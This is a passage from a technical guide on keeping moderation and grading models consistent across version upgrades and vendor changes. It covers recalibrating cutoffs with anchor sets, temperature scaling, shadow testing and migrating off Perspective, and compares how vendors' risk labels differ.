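If the anchors have human labels, the deployer can aim for the correct labels instead of the old version's. For a yes-or-no label, the deployer tries each possible cutoff on the anchors and keeps the one with the lowest loss $R(c)$, or the one that reaches the desired miss or false-alarm rate. For a graded rating, the deployer can use the equating formulas with the human ratings in place of the old version's.

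Sunkavalli tested corrections of this kind on the Portuguese essays. Each correction used 100 essays with human grades, and Sunkavalli then measured the error on 400 others. The errors are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight, and are averaged over the models in the study.

| Correction | Error, in points out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
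| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

Equipercentile equating, the most flexible of the three methods, did worst. It has to estimate the whole shape of both distributions, and with 100 essays, only a few fall near any one grade, so it partly fits random noise. It's a better choice for a deployer with thousands of scored cases, as in the Perspective example. The gap between the mean offset and linear equating is too small to show which is better.

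A mean offset based on only ten anchor essays cut the error to 167, about three quarters of the improvement that 100 essays gave, so even a small deployer can reasonably be expected to do this step. Collecting more anchors doesn't help much after that, because most of the remaining error comes from essays that the model and the human graders rank differently. The graders' own inconsistency probably also contributes.

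A mean offset greatly reduced the errors in pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite originally wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. It had graded 148 points too low on average, so the offset added roughly that much to every grade, including those of weak essays it had graded correctly. After the correction, the model wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of its decisions were still wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models should make such decisions alone.

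Correcting each version separately also removes false trends. If a school had switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years, its pupils would have seemed to get 133 points worse without any change in their writing. With a separate offset for each version, the apparent change was −0.1 points on average. The error for any one school would usually be larger, because its 100 anchors are a random sample, but 95% of the time it would be within 13 points. An error of that size hardly matters next to a shift of 133 points, but it matters more for an upgrade like the one from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, where the whole shift was only 19 points.

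Sunkavalli added these tests after registering the study's plan, so they are exploratory. They also used essays, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test for safety ratings.

### Repairing confidence with a temperature

Some deployers use a score as a probability, for instance to send every message with a 30% to 70% chance of harm to a person. For them, it matters whether the scores are calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts the cases into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

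$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in band $b$ and $N$ is the total.

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every log-odds value $z$ by one number, the temperature $T$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

The deployer chooses the $T$ that makes the human labels on a set of cases most probable. (This is separate from the temperature setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, although the formula is the same.)

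Hu fitted a temperature for each of six general-purpose models on half of the test items and measured the calibration error on the other half. The error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. All six models had been overconfident, with temperatures from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a message with log-odds of 4.5 has a raw score of 0.99, which becomes 0.84 with OLMo's temperature and 0.62 with Llama's.

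None of the flags changed, because rescaling doesn't move any score across the models' cutoff of 0.5. The corrected Llama would still flag 85% of harmless items, only with lower confidence.

At any other cutoff, temperature scaling does change decisions. A deployer who blocks messages above 0.9 and then applies Llama's temperature will block almost nothing, because a message would need a raw score above 0.9999999 to reach 0.9. To keep blocking the same messages, the deployer also has to convert the cutoff from 0.9 to about 0.56.

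A temperature also has to be fitted on the right kind of cases. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) fitted temperatures for guard models on XSTest and then used them on other test sets too. On users' prompts, the first Llama Guard's average error fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. On chatbots' answers, MD-Judge's error rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

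*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how well a correction still works when the inputs change. Putting the test texts in capital letters raised a model's calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on the normal texts reduced that error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised texts reduced it to 0.116. In a case like this, an old correction is better than none, but it's worth refitting when the traffic changes as well as when the model changes.

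### When no mapping helps

Converting scores can't undo a change in the order of the cases or a loss of resolution. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend recalibrating after an origin change, rescoring the cases after an order change, and not deploying a version that has lost resolution.

They fitted each of five mappings on 40 anchors, then used it to predict the new version's ratings of other proposals from the old version's ratings. For Qwen, the uncorrected old ratings were off by 0.83 points on average. The best mappings reduced this error only to 0.81, and three of the five increased it. For Gemma, the uncorrected ratings were off by 1.01 points, and all five mappings increased the error, to between 1.20 and 1.37.

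Some of the trouble with Gemma arose because the old version had rated all the anchors between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to show how the rest of the scale had changed. When Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to 24 of these anchors, it implied that a one-point difference on the old scale corresponded to 2.5 points on the new one. An anchor set has to cover the whole scale to support a mapping, even if most of its cases lie near the cutoff.

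Better anchors would have helped only to a limited extent, because a mapping can correct the average and still leave most individual cases as far off as before. Zhang and Yang also fitted a straight line to the entire pool, which reduced the variation in how far proposals' ratings had moved by less than 8%. The standard deviation of these changes fell from 1.14 points to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma. Some of the remaining variation is random variation between runs, which no mapping can remove. Even so, this is a poor result for Qwen, whose upgrade looked most like a simple shift.

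Converting scores with a mapping fitted on the anchors is often good enough for a decision with a fixed cutoff. After the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions disagreed on 33% of accept-or-reject decisions, and the mapping cut this to 19%. It couldn't have changed which proposals were in the top 30%, because applying one increasing function to all the scores preserves their order.

Rescoring matters most where a system combines old and new scores. Suppose a platform suspends users whose average risk score over six months is too high. If a new version of the model ranks messages in a different order, the platform can't convert the scores it stored from the old version and has to rescore those messages with the new one.

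A moderation system may not have to rescore every message when its model changes. Zhang and Yang tried to identify the items that the new Qwen would rate in its top 30%, using a limited number of calls to it. They measured success by F1, where 1 is a perfect match. The old ratings alone reached 0.78, and combining them with 80 to 150 new ratings raised this to between 0.90 and 0.94. In moderation, it makes sense to rescore the messages near the cutoff first.

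If the new version no longer makes fine distinctions between cases, the deployer can stay on the old one or try another prompt. Changing the prompt partly restored the range of Mistral's ratings. The deployer could also have the model list the problems with each case and let a separate rule turn the list into a label, since the new Mistral could still find flaws. Nobody seems to have tested how well that works.

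### Labels that come without scores

If a model returns only a label, the deployer can't move the cutoff but can change the downstream rule. Suppose version B returned "medium risk" for scores from 0.09 to 0.50, without the scores themselves. If blocking only "high risk" messages now missed too many harmful ones, the deployer could block "medium risk" messages as well. Per thousand messages, this would catch 96 harmful ones instead of 60 but block 135 harmless ones instead of 18, and the deployer could not choose a cutoff in between. Sending the medium-risk messages to human reviewers instead would avoid the additional wrongful blocks but require 153 reviews.

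Sometimes a deployer has access to a score but doesn't use it. OpenAI, for example, suggests using its flags for a first decision and its scores for logging, routing and human review. A deployer who stores both can replace OpenAI's hidden cutoff with a visible one whenever the flags shift.

A deployer using a general-purpose model can ask it for a confidence score with each label. Hu had models rate their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10. For all six general-purpose models, the stated scores were better calibrated than the models' internally computed probabilities, but less useful for identifying wrong verdicts. A ten-point scale is also coarse, and it leaves few places to put a cutoff if most answers are 8 or 9. The deployer could also run the model several times and count the flags, but this costs several times as much.

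The deployer can also rewrite the prompt, for example by defining "high risk" and adding examples of borderline cases. This moves the implied cutoff, but it's hard to predict how far or even in which direction. When Hu reworded the instructions without changing the policy, Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%. The same rewording made OLMo-2-7B stricter on XSTest, raising its false-alarm rate from 9% to 14% and cutting its miss rate from 16% to 4%. A prompt that a deployer tuned to make the old version more lenient could therefore make its successor stricter. Stating the desired share of flags seems no more reliable, since Guo's reviewers didn't keep to a stated acceptance rate.

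After any change to the prompt, including adding a request for a number, the deployer has to score the anchors again. The examples in the prompt shouldn't come from the anchor set, because a model will probably do well on cases whose answers are in the prompt, and this would make the new prompt look better than it is.

### Changing over

Recalibration takes time, so the deployer needs to control when the new version takes over. That usually means pinning, which is requesting a specific dated version by name. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the reference page for its moderation service, lists both a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and the name omni-moderation-latest. Code that uses the "latest" name will presumably switch to OpenAI's next moderation model as soon as the company reassigns the name. Sunkavalli recommends dated versions wherever vendors offer them, but found that several of the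 names in the essay study could later refer to a different model.

Pinning a model version only delays the change. Judging by the notice vendors gave before retiring models in Facchini's study, a deployer should be able to finish a changeover within three months. Behaviour can also change while the dated model name stays the same, which is a good reason to keep rescoring the anchors in the meantime.

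The next step is to run both versions side by side while the old one still makes the decisions. Engineers call this running the new model in shadow, and Feedzai's system has built-in support for it. The deployer can measure error rates on the anchors and count how many flags the new version would produce on live traffic. It can then choose what to hold constant, refit the cutoff and estimate the reviewers' workload before the change affects users.

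Reviewers should then read the messages whose label would change. Both versions make the same mistakes on messages they label alike, so only the messages they label differently can show which version makes fewer mistakes. If they disagree on 200 of 10,000 live messages, reviewers need to read only those 200 to compare them. This step is needed even when both versions flag the same number of messages. With a cutoff of 0.20, version B flags 170 of the 1,000 messages, just as A did, but at least 16 labels change. Reading the changed cases won't reveal harmful messages that both versions miss, so it doesn't replace the anchors.

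Deployers benefit from writing down beforehand what would stop an update. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest setting minimum requirements for each category of risk and holding back an update that fails any of them, even if its average score is better. For a moderation system, one requirement might be that the miss rate for threats of violence stays below 5%. Another should be that the labels keep their exact form, since a program that looks for "high risk" may ignore "High-risk".

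Chishti and colleagues tried their approach on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. Code for database queries and logins stayed fairly stable across models, but several models had trouble with tasks that required a strict output format, which an overall score could have hidden. The trial was small, and the researchers chose their pass marks by intuition. They also note that the same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next, so a deployer should run each test several times before rejecting a version.

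After the switch, the deployer should remain able to return to the old version for as long as the vendor offers it. Returning also requires restoring the old cutoff. If the deployer moved from version A to B with a cutoff of 0.20, then returned to A in a hurry without changing the cutoff, A could flag far more messages than it ever had. Storing the version, prompt and cutoff as one unit prevents this. Once the vendor retires the old version, the deployer needs another fallback, such as another vendor's model or human review of everything near the cutoff.

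Finally, every stored label needs a record of its date and the version, prompt and cutoff that produced it. Pozzobon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the date on which they scored each model, and ask benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models, and mark or remove any they can't rescore. A moderation team needs the same kind of record when a user appeals against a block from last spring. Without it, the team can't tell whether the message would still be labelled "high risk" today, or whether the label came from a version it has since replaced for flagging too much.

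## Comparing labels from different vendors

Moving to another vendor's model is harder than upgrading to a new version, because the two vendors' labels may not measure the same thing. A "high" label can mean that content is very likely to be harmful, or that the harm would be severe.

The Gemini API's filter rates how likely content is to be unsafe, while Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, rates how severe it is. In an example from Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who build on Gemini, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", but many people would find the slashing worse. Microsoft gives a message telling someone to kill themselves as an example of medium severity, and keeps "high" for content such as instructions for suicide. A filter based on probability would probably rate that message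 "high", because it's so clearly abusive.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a filter from Amazon's cloud division AWS, returns its confidence grades only in words (AWS, *GuardrailContentFilter*). Google has two rows in the table because its cloud platform for businesses also grades severity.

| Service | What it grades | Form of the answer | Categories | Default cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Confidence that the content fits the category | Score from 0 to 1, and a flag | 13 | Unpublished |
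| Gemini API | Probability of harm | "Negligible" to "high" | 5 adjustable | Filter off by default; scores behind the words unpublished |
| Google's cloud platform | Probability and severity | A score and a word for each | 4 adjustable | Two conflicting defaults; scores behind the words unpublished |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity | "Safe" to "high", or 0 to 7 | 4 | Levels described with examples; default setting not stated |
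| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Confidence | "None" to "high" | 6 | Unpublished |
| Mistral moderation | Confidence | Score from 0 to 1, and a flag | Several, including hate and self-harm | 0.1 in a sample response; customers can change it |

A score of 0.8 has no common meaning across these services. In Google's sample outputs, a probability of 0.72 is "medium" and 0.95 is "high", so 0.8 could be either. Azure offers a severity scale from 0 to 7 instead of a probability, and "high" starts at 6, according to Microsoft's *Transparency Note*. Dividing 6 by 7 gives 0.86, which looks like an OpenAI score but measures how severe the content is rather than how confident the model is.

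The word "high" also has opposite effects in the vendors' settings. A Gemini customer who blocks only "high", or an Azure customer who sets the threshold to "high", gets the most lenient filter short of turning it off. (Microsoft calls the Azure setting the "most restrictive", which seems to be a mistake, since it flags only the most severe content.) In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "high" is the strictest setting and blocks even content that the filter considers harmful with low confidence. A customer who copied the setting "high" from Azure to Bedrock would therefore block more content.

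The categories also differ between vendors. OpenAI counts abuse of a group such as chess players as harassment and keeps "hate" for protected groups, while Microsoft includes harassment and bullying in its hate category. OpenAI has three self-harm categories and Microsoft has one, but neither Bedrock's filters nor Google's adjustable filters have a category called self-harm. A deployer who sends OpenAI's self-harm flags to a crisis team would have no obvious replacement label after switching to Bedrock or Google. The lowest levels also differ in meaning. Microsoft's description of low-severity hate includes content that defends or praises an identity group, which a filter that scores the probability of hate should rate near zero.

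### Seven systems on the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) measured how much moderation systems disagree about hate speech. The researchers generated more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, most of them hateful. A typical one states that all or some members of a group "are ruining our country", and many also call for violence. The templates let the researchers substitute any of 125 groups while keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

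They scored the sentences with OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, Perspective, and four general-purpose models. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's service. The size of the gap depended on the group:

| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.03 |
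| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.10 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.40 |

OpenAI's large difference probably comes from its definition of hate, which covers religion but not political views.

To convert Perspective scores into OpenAI scores, a deployer would have to, on average, subtract 0.09 for sentences about "woke people" and add 0.23 for sentences about Christians. A single offset halfway between these would be wrong by 0.16 for both groups.

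A more flexible conversion could match these two averages, but it would still fail wherever two services rank the sentences differently. Mistral's service gave positive sentences about white nationalists an average above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences about "woke people". OpenAI's service ranked the two sets the other way, with averages of 0.02 and 0.417. No cutoff on Mistral's scale would reproduce OpenAI's decisions on both. A deployer could try a separate conversion for each group, but would first have to detect which group a message is about, and coded hate speech often doesn't name one.

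Fasching and Lelkes also estimated each system's implied cutoff by comparing its scores with its yes-or-no verdicts. The cutoff was about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and 0.629 for Mistral's, regardless of the group. A score of 0.5 would therefore lead to a flag from OpenAI's service but not from Mistral's. Mistral's service was still stricter on most of these sentences because its scores were much higher.

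The general-purpose models had no single cutoff. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for those with slurs against Black people. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the estimated cutoff for some slurs was close to zero, mostly because the models flagged nearly every sentence with those slurs, which left too few unflagged ones to locate a cutoff.

The choice of prompt doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. On a sample of 1,000 sentences, each general-purpose model gave nearly the same answers under ten different prompts, but the models disagreed with one another. The sentences are artificial, though, and the exact gaps are probably out of date because the general-purpose models are from 2024.

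A high average isn't necessarily a fault either, because the sentences were meant to be hateful. The positive sentences are better evidence of false alarms. On the positive sentences without slurs, Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1, at least five times the average of most other systems.

### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

To find out which vendor makes fewer mistakes, a deployer needs items with trustworthy labels. Hu's benchmark, Safety-Flag, takes about 200 such items from each of seven public datasets. The datasets include attempts to trick a chatbot, insults in conversations, and subtle prejudice expressed without slurs. Hu tested six general-purpose models, four guard models and three reference models on these items.

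Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, labeled 82.7% of the items correctly, and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini labeled 84.7% correctly. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 6% and missed 25%. On 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, Gemma would flag about 337 and gpt-4.1-mini about 126. Gemma would catch 17 more harmful messages but raise 194 more false alarms, so it's the better choice only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

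The guard models had fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but two of them missed many more harmful items. These figures leave out a dataset of everyday moral questions, which guard models aren't designed to answer.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (average) | 33% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5% | 35% |
| WildGuard | 13% | 11% |
| ShieldGemma | 4% | 50% |
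| Aegis | 19% | 17% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged most of the harmless items, which raises the average false-alarm rate for the general-purpose models. Without it, the average is about 23%, still higher than the rate of any guard model. ShieldGemma's miss rate is partly due to its policy, which covers only four kinds of harm. WildGuard and Aegis look like the best compromise here, but their training data overlapped with some of the test datasets, so they may do worse on a deployer's own messages.

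*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services in 2024 with about five million queries. The table shows results for two of its four datasets. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments written by people, while ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences with implicit prejudice.

| Service | False alarms, Civil Comments | Misses, Civil Comments | False alarms, ToxiGen | Misses, ToxiGen |
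|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 7% | 52% |
| Google's text moderation | 58% | 2% | 39% | 36% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20% | 28% | 16% | 64% |
| OpenAI moderation | 17% | 26% | 6% | 33% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 1% | 75% |

OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is doubtful. Half of the items are harmful, so OpenAI's reported accuracy of 70% would imply a miss rate of about 54%.

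Some of these errors come from the cutoff rather than from an inability to tell harmful sentences from harmless ones. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, but its accuracy was only 62%. If the scores of harmful and harmless sentences followed bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would give an accuracy of about 75%. Perspective missed three quarters of the harmful sentences and flagged almost no harmless ones, so a lower cutoff would have raised its accuracy. Of the five vendors, only Perspective's gave deployers much guidance on choosing a cutoff.

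A lower cutoff wouldn't help much with errors that depend on the target group. In one test with 200 toxic and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, Google's service labeled 385 of the 400 sentences as toxic. All five services relied heavily on words that name a group, so they flagged many harmless sentences containing those words and missed insults without them.

The audit is too old to use for choosing a vendor now. OpenAI has since replaced its model, and the audit tested Microsoft's older service, Azure Content Moderator. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, that service used binary classification for each type of content, while Azure AI Content Safety has several severity levels.

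### The closure of Perspective

Many deployers have to change vendors this month. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, won't offer direct migration support. A newspaper that holds back every comment with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.8 will need a new score and a new cutoff.

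In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training data in 29. Nobody will be able to rerun those measurements after Perspective closes.

Perspective's scores were hard to translate into probabilities of harm because Jigsaw normalised them on data that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose 80% of the comments that score 0.8 in such data are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, the odds for the same score fall to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. If the new vendor's scores are calibrated to real traffic, the matching cutoff could be far below 0.8.

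To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The release includes record identifiers but not the texts, so users have to download those from the original sources. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the scores only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

A deployer can still use them to find a starting point for a new cutoff. If 6% of the comments in a suitable dataset scored above 0.8 on Perspective, the newspaper can run the same comments through the new service and find the score that 6% of them exceed. This is equipercentile equating again, and it will still work after Perspective closes.

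The archive is less useful when the newspaper's own comments differ from those in the public datasets. Some texts may also have become unavailable since the datasets were published, particularly posts that users or platforms have deleted. And a new vendor may have trained its model on these datasets, so the model could separate toxic from harmless texts better in them than in new data.

Matching Perspective's decisions also means copying its mistakes. In one study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. A cutoff fitted to Perspective's Hindi scores could therefore let through abuse that the new service can recognise. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a comment, so a new service that reads the whole comment may correctly flag some long comments that Perspective passed.

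The archived scores may not reflect what a deployer originally wanted either. Google's retraining had greatly lowered the scores by 2023, so a cutoff set in 2020 and never updated was already letting more content through.

Deployers who still use Perspective would do best to score a sample of their own messages before the service closes. Scoring 10,000 messages takes less than three hours at one request per second, the limit during the 2024 audit. In February, Jigsaw stopped considering requests for higher limits.

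### Moving a rule to another vendor

The newspaper must first decide which of the new categories should trigger each rule. Perspective's "toxicity" covers comments rude enough to make people leave a discussion, but none of OpenAI's 13 categories covers rudeness in general. The newspaper could combine the scores for harassment, hate and violence, but some merely rude comments would get through. If each of the three wrongly flagged 2% of harmless comments, the combined rule could wrongly flag up to 6%, so the newspaper should check the combined rule's error rates as well as each category's.

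Next, both services should score the same messages, and people should label those messages under the deployer's own policy. Using the old vendor's labels as the correct answers would count every improvement by the new vendor as an error. The deployer can then use half of the messages to choose a cutoff for each category and the other half to check the error rates. Even a rough estimate of those rates requires at least 100 harmless and 100 harmful messages per category.

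Some services offer only a few cutoffs. Bedrock, for example, has three filter strengths besides "none". If "medium" flagged 1% of harmless messages and "high" flagged 4%, a deployer who wanted 2% would have to pick one of them or send some flagged messages to human reviewers. The default strength for harmful content on the AWS console is "medium", according to Turbot's *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, but there's no reason to expect it to match another vendor's default.

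The deployer should then check the results separately for each language and for messages about particular groups. Suppose each service wrongly flags 90 of 900 harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 100 of the 900 mention Muslims. If the old service flagged 10 of those 100 and the new one flags 25, the false-alarm rate for messages that mention Muslims has risen from 10% to 25%, even though the overall rate is unchanged. With 100 messages, a measured rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so this difference is real, but a much smaller one would be hard to detect.

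A deployer who finds a gap like this may not be able to fix it by changing the cutoff. Raising the cutoff for everyone would let through more abuse, including abuse of the same group. It may be better to have human reviewers check messages that mention the group and score near the cutoff, or to choose another vendor.

A comparison of two vendors' labels becomes outdated when either vendor updates its model. This matters most for companies that use several vendors, for example with one as a backup. A company with five vendors has ten pairs to compare. Setting each vendor's cutoffs separately against the same human labels is simpler, because an update by one vendor then affects only that vendor's cutoffs.

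### Giving every model the same policy

In principle, vendors could avoid much of this work by agreeing on common definitions. If "hate" covered the same groups everywhere, deployers would have fewer categories to match by hand. Microsoft's descriptions of its severity levels, with an example for each, are a good template for such definitions. But a shared definition of a threat doesn't set the confidence threshold for flagging one. Vendors would also have to agree on policies for very different customers, even though a children's game and a war museum shouldn't block the same things.

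Deployers can instead write their own policy and give it to a general-purpose model, or to a guard model that accepts written policies. They could then keep the policy when they switch vendors. This works only if different models apply the same text in similar ways.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a check of Safety-Flag's labels, in which Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 label 150 items under the same written policy, without seeing the existing labels. The two models' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That corresponds to about six disagreements. The items came from public benchmarks and half of them were harmful, so the models may agree less often on the borderline cases in a deployer's traffic.

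Agreement between models also doesn't show that they apply the policy correctly. On the 25 items from the dataset behind the Aegis guard model, the two models' agreement with each other was 0.91, but their agreement with the dataset's labels was only 0.68 and 0.61. The labels may be wrong, or both models may interpret the policy in a way its writers didn't intend. A deployer can find out which only by having people label some of the cases.

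Other studies found less agreement. The six general-purpose models in Safety-Flag received the same instruction, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 10% to 85%. The models that Fasching and Lelkes tested disagreed even when the prompt defined hate speech. Those models are older than the pair that agreed closely, and many of Hu's are much smaller, so capable models may follow policies better now. But Guo had recent models review papers using the same official form, and the share they accepted ranged from 10% to 62%.

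A written policy is therefore worth having, but it doesn't replace testing each model on the same labeled messages. The policy also needs its own version number, since rewording a prompt can move the implied cutoff. In their paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues warn that prompts are versioned no more carefully than models were.
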